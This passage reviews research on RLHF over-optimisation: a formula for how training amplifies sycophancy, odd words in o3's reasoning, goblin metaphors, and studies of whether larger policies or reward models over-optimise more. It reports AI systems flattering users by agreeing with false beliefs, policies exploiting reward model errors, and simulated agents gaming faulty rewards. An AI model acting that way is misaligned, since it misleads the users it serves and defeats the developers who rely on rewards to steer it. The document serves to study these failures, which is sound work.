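Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Let p be the starting policy's chance of agreeing. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over its agreeing responses, m₀ the average over its correcting responses, and Z the average over all of them. Under the best policy, the chance of agreeing changes by

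p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

So agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When optimisation is light, this happens if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. If the reward model fits labellers' choices exactly, the difference in average score equals the average log-odds that labellers choose an agreeing response over a correction.

Take the simple case in which all agreeing responses score the same and so do all corrections. Suppose the starting policy agrees 20% of the time, and labellers choose agreement over correction 55% of the time:

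| β | Chance of agreeing after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

The factor p(1 − p) is small when a model almost always sticks to the facts, so its rate of agreement rises little. If it agrees 0.1% of the time at the start, that rises to only 0.7% at β = 0.1.

Average scores can mislead when optimisation is strong. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 95% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 5%, perhaps the most charming ones, score 1. Agreement then averages only 0.05, and at β = 1 training reduces it from 20% to 14% of responses. At β = 0.1, the few agreeing responses that score 1 become so common that agreement rises to 65%. A developer who tested only the lightly trained version would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

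Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief to each of a set of factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling picked agreeing responses more often as n grew, and on the rest it picked them less often. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from.

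The best-of-n result is good evidence for the mechanism because the researchers classified the prompts using another model's responses. The 30–40% figure is a less certain guide to everyday use because the researchers told a model to agree or disagree rather than letting it do so on its own. The reward models favoured the correction for most prompts.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, because that person may share the mistake. A thumbs-up button collects this kind of judgement. They haven't tested this, but it could plausibly explain why a reward based on thumbs ratings would tilt GPT-4o towards agreement.

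The formula holds for any yes-or-no feature of a response, whether that is agreeing with the user or mentioning a goblin. In its audit, OpenAI looked for the same kind of score gap between responses that mentioned goblins and those that didn't. Optimisation can turn a slight preference into a conspicuous habit, but it doesn't create the gap.

### Odd words in reasoning text

In 2025, people reading the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model writes before it answers noticed that words such as "disclaim", "marinade", "overshadow" and "illusions" kept appearing where they made little sense, sometimes several in a row. By October there was enough odd text of this kind for 1a3orn (2025) to attempt a classification in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*.

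Some of the same words appeared in GPT-5's reasoning. One reader found nothing similar in reasoning from DeepSeek and Qwen models. When a user put the odd words into a prompt, o3 did the task without commenting on them. When the user substituted random words, o3 commented on the nonsense and its output changed. This informal test suggests that o3 had come to treat the odd words as filler.

Later models haven't followed a single trend. GPT-5.1's reasoning reads more like ordinary English. But Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, examined GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026 and found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Using non-Latin scripts is a different oddity from repeating an English word and may have a different cause.

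Nobody has shown that a learned reward causes the recurring words. A reward that checks only the final answer would neither favour nor discourage them, so they could spread by accident if they appeared in successful attempts. Someone who had seen samples of o3's reasoning from before its safety training thought that the safety training was largely responsible for the repetition, because it applied supervised fine-tuning directly to the reasoning. If so, the repetition came largely from imitation rather than from a reward.

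### Mild habits and collapsed text

The habits in products look tame next to the over-trained summariser or the stories that all ended in wedding parties:

| Case | What recurs | How often | Is the text still useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser at 250 nats | A misspelt template | Close variants in all eight printed samples | Barely |
| Sentiment-trained GPT | A wedding party | Every story, as one researcher recalls | Fluent, but often beside the point |
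| Over-trained Constitutional AI | A reassuring line | Most hostile prompts | Often, apart from the extra line |
| GPT-4o update | Praise and agreement | No published rate | Fluent, but a poor guide for decisions |
| GPT-5 models | Creature metaphors | No published rate; rare in simple chats | Yes |
| o3 reasoning | A few odd words | No published rate | The answers are |

The best argument for treating these as one phenomenon at different strengths is that the same formula can produce both extremes. In the earlier example, a response that mentions a goblin appears once in 10,000 times and earns a bonus of 0.1. At β = 0.1, the rate rises to about 1 in 3,700, which hardly anyone would notice. With the same bonus at β = 0.01, it rises to 69%, a collapse similar to the wedding party example.

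Constitutional AI's stock reassurance is an intermediate case, as are the stray tokens in otherwise fluent stories, which Motwani and colleagues class as exploiting the reward. The goblins also fit the theoretical explanation that sameness across unrelated prompts comes from the reward or the starting policy. Many companies' models share the river metaphor for time, so a single reward probably doesn't explain it, but the goblins seem to be specific to OpenAI.

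The goblin metaphors may not be a result of over-optimisation, though. They are ordinary English, and OpenAI reports no fall in quality, whereas the summariser's quality collapsed on text unlike anything its reward model had seen. They aren't mode collapse in the strict sense either, because a policy that mentions goblins in a small share of responses can vary everything else. The sycophantic GPT-4o comes closer to over-optimisation, since the update rewarded user approval and users got worse advice. But sycophancy need not involve mode collapse, because agreeing with each user can produce very different text for different people.

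Another difference is that OpenAI's habit developed across several models, under a mixture of rewards and with recycled training data, whereas an experimental policy usually trains against one reward in one continuous run. Imitation can keep a habit going after the reward for it is gone, and the formula for the best policy doesn't cover that effect.

The goblins probably arose the same way as the wedding parties, from a reward that favours some content regardless of the request. The GPT-4o update also amplified a small bias, but it didn't make responses converge on one theme. The o3 words can't be grouped with either until someone finds their cause. A direct test for the goblins would be to train one policy against the Nerdy reward at several penalty weights, count the mentions of creatures, and ask people to judge the responses. If mentions rose smoothly towards one in every reply as the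 penalty weakened, and quality fell along the way, the mild habit and the collapse would be different degrees of the same effect. OpenAI has the reward and could run this test, but it hasn't published one.

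## Do larger models follow the same course?

Most controlled experiments on over-optimisation have used policies with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Released models can be much larger, such as the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and it isn't obvious whether size should make the problem better or worse. A more capable policy might find the reward model's errors sooner. But it might also need less optimisation because it starts out better, and a larger reward model would have fewer errors to find.

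Researchers can test the effect of model size by enlarging the policy while keeping the reward model fixed, enlarging the reward model while keeping the policy fixed, or enlarging both. Because a reward model usually begins as a copy of the fine-tuned policy, the two tend to grow together in practice, so their effects are hard to separate.

In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty, π₀ · e^(r/β) / Z, depends on the starting policy π₀, the reward r and the penalty strength β, but not on the number of parameters. A larger policy trained with the same r and β would therefore have a different optimum only because its starting policy is different. Real runs can stop well short of the optimum, though, and a larger policy might get closer to it in the same number of steps.

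### A larger policy against the same reward model

In the most direct test, from 2022, Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy began with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. They got similar results when they repeated the test with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

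An invented example shows how these findings fit together. Suppose that at the peak, the small policy's gold score has risen from 0 to 1.0 and its proxy score from 0 to 1.6. The large policy's gold score has risen from 0.4 to 1.2 and its proxy score from 0.4 to 1.8. The large policy's gold score has risen by less than the small policy's (0.8 compared with 1.0), but the proxy score is 0.6 higher than the gold score for both.

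The 6-billion-parameter policy moved a shorter distance in KL than the smaller one over the same number of training steps, although the researchers had thought a larger policy might over-optimise much faster. They tentatively explain this by treating RLHF as Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior. On this view, extra parameters improve the prior by modelling the human demonstrations better, but they don't put more pressure on the reward model.

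Gao and colleagues caution that they tried only two policy sizes and may have missed a trend. The sizes differ by a factor of five, which is a narrow range for predicting what a policy 50 times larger would do. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the same as the larger policy, so it may have been no better than that policy at recognising subtle faults.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained much larger policies, GLM models with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters, against a fixed reward model. They measured the improvement on mathematics, programming and science questions with known answers. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain fell from 4.4 percentage points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. Larger policies also gained less when the reward model had 200 billion parameters.

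This agrees with the smaller gain that Gao and colleagues saw, but larger policies may gain less partly because they have less room to improve. The 9-billion-parameter policy started with an average score of about 32% on these tests, so its gain removed about 6.5% of its errors. If the largest policy had started at 70% (an invented figure), a gain of 1.9 points would have removed almost the same share. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate rewards limit the gains.

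A smaller gain also isn't evidence of more over-optimisation. Hou and colleagues compare policy sizes by their improvement at the end of training. They don't plot quality against KL for each size, so the largest policy could have peaked early, late or not at all. They do follow the 9-billion-parameter policy through training on more than 200,000 prompts. Its reward rose steadily, while its accuracy in mathematics and programming improved quickly and then levelled off without falling, which is the milder pattern.

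Shrinking gains may depend partly on the training prompts. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that prompts chosen with the help of a small model also improved the training of a large one. However, performance dropped when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%.

### A larger reward model against the same policy

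Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models were harder to over-optimise, but the labels in their experiments contained no noise. Hou and colleagues' results are less clear. With four sampled responses per prompt, PPO raised a 9-billion-parameter policy's average score on five tests from 50.7% to 52.3% when the reward model was the same size, and to 53.5% when it had 32 billion parameters. With 16 responses per prompt, the averages were 53.0% with the smaller reward model and 53.6% with the larger one.

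On AlignBench, which tests how well open-ended answers match human preferences, the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have overfitted noise in the preference data. If so, the benefit of a larger reward model is least certain for open-ended tasks, where developers have no alternative to a learned reward. The comparison covers only two reward models, and the explanation is untested.

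### When both models grow

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that larger reward models were more robust. Gao and colleagues point out, though, that the policies grew along with the reward models, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of a larger policy.

The same is true of an open reproduction of the 2020 summarisation study. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained open Pythia models at three sizes. They ran the whole procedure with four random seeds at each size and used GPT-3.5 to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. GPT-3.5 preferred the PPO policies' summaries more often as model size increased, and it chose those of the best 6.9-billion-parameter model nearly 80% of the time.

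Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs went wrong. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats, and the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Both still earned a higher reward, even after KL penalties of about 2.5 and 4.3 (β = 0.05). One printed summary begins "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia" and continues without spaces until it asks for opinions and advice. The over-trained summariser from 2020 also ended its summaries with a plea for help.

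The policy's size isn't the only suspect, because the smallest reward model was also the worst:

| Parameters | Reward model's accuracy on labellers' choices | Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | about 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 76.7% |

The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 less than half the time, so training against it could easily produce summaries that GPT-3.5 disliked, whatever the size of the policy. Chance may also have played a part, since the other two runs at that size didn't fail this way. Huang and colleagues describe over-optimisation only in the smallest models. But if two of the twelve runs failed at random, regardless of size, both would be among the four smallest about 9% of the time.

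### Preference training without a separate reward model

Direct preference methods tie the two sizes together completely. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the stages in Olmo 3's training. It uses the formula for the best policy to write the reward as β log(π/π₀) + β log Z. Two responses to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the usual loss for a reward model gives

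loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

The loss now contains only the policy and its starting point, so the policy serves as its own reward model. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls only from 0.69 to 0.63. To predict the labeller's choice with 90% confidence, the policy would have to change the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 3.5 billion. A low β therefore allows the policy to move very far from its starting point.

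In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarising Reddit posts. They used Pythia models of the same three sizes as Huang and colleagues, with seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own.

All three methods over-optimised. As the KL divergence increased, the judge's preference for the policy's summaries rose and then fell. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described these curves well, but a parabola in the square root of the KL divergence described them about equally well.

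Size made a clear difference. With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further in KL, performed worse and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation, and showed little or none with IPO, a related method. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, whereas IPO penalises a gap that is smaller or larger than a fixed target.

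The largest model still over-optimised with the other two methods. In runs with a weak constraint, it did best within the first quarter of one pass through the data (about 23,000 comparisons). After that, its summaries got worse while the KL divergence kept rising. Developers who evaluate only the final model would miss this early peak.

Reliance on response length may explain some of the difference between model sizes. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a response predicted the reward implied by the policy much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. They hypothesise that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features such as length, which can be misleading on unfamiliar text.

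DPO over-optimises even though it doesn't query a separate reward model about new responses. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the comparisons it trains on leave the policy's behaviour on other responses largely undetermined. Suppose the only data on two equally likely responses are one vote for each. A policy that gives each response 50% has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that gives each 1% and puts the other 98% on a response nobody has judged.

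These results can't separate the effect of policy size from that of reward model size, because the same network serves as both. They agree with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models are more robust, and don't contradict their finding that policy size hardly matters.

### Abrupt shifts in simulations

The strongest evidence that greater capability can make over-optimisation worse comes from outside language modelling. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak and blood glucose control. They wrote nine faulty rewards by hand, such as average speed in place of commuting time, and measured the true reward that each one stood in for. They varied the agents' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

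The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these the agent's behaviour changed abruptly. In the clearest example, an agent controlled cars trying to join a motorway. Small agents merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the slip road, so the cars already on the motorway, which outnumbered them, kept moving fast. Average speed rose, but so did average commuting time, because the stopped cars made no progress.

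Greater capability wasn't always harmful. In the Atari game, one faulty reward encouraged the agent to survive without shooting. Larger agents flew better and survived longer, which also raised the true score. Pan and colleagues expected their results to matter beyond simulations because developers keep enlarging their models, and a sudden shift gives little warning.

The results don't transfer directly to RLHF. The rewards were fixed formulas, whereas a learned reward model can itself improve with size. The exploits also required some skill, whereas any language model can easily end a story with a wedding or add a kind closing line, so a larger policy has little advantage in exploiting a reward for either. Size would help more if the exploit were a subtly false argument that persuades the judge. Gao and colleagues didn't expect such exploits from their 2022 models, and a fivefold increase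 in size could easily be too small to reach any threshold at which they appear.

### Variety within model families

None of these studies measured how mode collapse varies with model size. The closest evidence is a comparison of finished models. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models 1,100 prompts that ought to produce varied answers, such as a request for a riddle, and sampled ten answers to each. They counted two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new names didn't count as different. They applied this rule with a classifier that matched human labels on 79% of test pairs.

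The researchers also calculated a utility score. It gives each new answer credit for quality, as scored by a reward model, and gives repeats nothing. Later answers count for less because a user may have stopped reading. These are the results for the two families whose sizes are public:

| Model | Parameters | Different answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
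| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |

Larger models mostly gave fewer different answers. The Llama models come from three releases, but variety also fell with size within both Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't fit the trend, and it is the only one from its release. GPT-4o was also an exception, giving slightly more varied answers than GPT-4o mini.

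Some of the variety lost in larger models was not useful. The smallest Llama model gave the largest number of distinct answers but had the lowest utility in the table, presumably because many of its answers were poor. That explanation doesn't fit Gemma 2, whose smallest model had the highest utility as well as the most variety.

Zhang and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models, so the table can't show whether fine-tuning narrowed the larger models' output more. Their output may have been less varied to begin with. A large model that has learned which riddle people tell most often may favour it before any preference training, and a reward that scores all good riddles equally wouldn't change that. Developers may also train their larger models differently.

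Large models can still collapse. Si and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas, and it converged on two proposals. Its reward came from real experiments, not a reward model, so a larger or better reward model would not have helped. They trained no smaller model for comparison, so the study doesn't show how size affects collapse.

### Whether the findings conflict

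The language model results on quality are fairly consistent when policy size and reward model size are considered separately. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy gained less from a fixed proxy without exploiting it more, and Hou and colleagues also found smaller gains. Larger models did better in the Pythia experiments, but the policy's capacity and the quality of its reward increased together, so the better reward model alone could explain the improvement. The exception is the AlignBench result, where a larger reward model did worse.

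The *NoveltyBench* results don't contradict any of this, because a policy can write better answers but fewer kinds of them. The traffic simulations don't contradict it either, and are better read as a warning about extrapolation. Among the language model studies, only Gao and colleagues' directly tested whether a larger policy over-optimises a fixed proxy more, and its two policies differed in size by a factor of five.

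The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models are the largest policies in these studies for which independently judged quality was plotted against KL. Bai and colleagues published curves for models of up to 52 billion parameters, but they checked quality with a second reward model trained on similar data. Hou and colleagues studied models of up to 200 billion parameters but did not include such curves. Other studies may have plotted these curves for larger policies, and developers may have unpublished results for much larger ones. But the largest Llama 3.1 model is nearly 60 times the size of the Pythia models, so applying their curves to it is a long extrapolation.

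### An experiment that would separate the effects

Suppose a developer had one family of models with 1, 7, 70 and 400 billion parameters, all pretrained and fine-tuned on the same data, and could use each size as both policy and reward model. Training all four policies against the 7-billion-parameter reward model would isolate the effect of policy size. Training the 7-billion-parameter policy against all four reward models would isolate the effect of reward model size. Pairing each policy with a reward model of its own size would show what happens when both grow. Together, these experiments would require ten distinct pairs.

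Researchers should train all the reward models on the same comparisons, including responses from policies of every size. Otherwise the largest policy's responses would differ most from the training data, and the effect of that difference would look like an effect of size. People should judge a sample of the results, and any model used as a judge should come from another model family and be at least as capable as the largest policy.

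Each run should continue well past its peak, with a weak KL penalty or none. At regular KL intervals, the researchers would record the proxy score and judged quality, and sample at least 50 responses to each of several hundred prompts. They would then count the different good answers to each prompt, the phrases shared across prompts and the repetition within each response. They should measure the starting policies in the same way, because a large model that ends with three kinds of answer may have started with four.

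Each pair needs several seeds. If a fifth of runs collapse, there is a 41% chance of seeing no collapse in four seeds and an 11% chance in ten. Ten seeds for each of the ten pairs would mean 100 runs, 30 of them with a 400-billion-parameter model. A second set with checkable answers would show how much variety is lost when the reward is correct.

If policy size doesn't matter, the gap between proxy and judged quality at a given KL should be similar for every size, and judged quality should peak at the same KL. If larger policies are better at exploiting the reward model's errors, they should have a wider gap or an earlier peak, perhaps only above some size. Collapse could worsen with size even if the gap and the peak stayed the same, and the number of good answers would then fall by a larger proportion in larger policies.

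As a first step, best-of-n sampling would take much less compute because it needs no policy training. With n = 1,000, it reaches a KL divergence of about 6 nats from the initial model, enough to compare the early part of the quality curves for open models of very different sizes. The full experiment would still be needed to show how long training affects variety.
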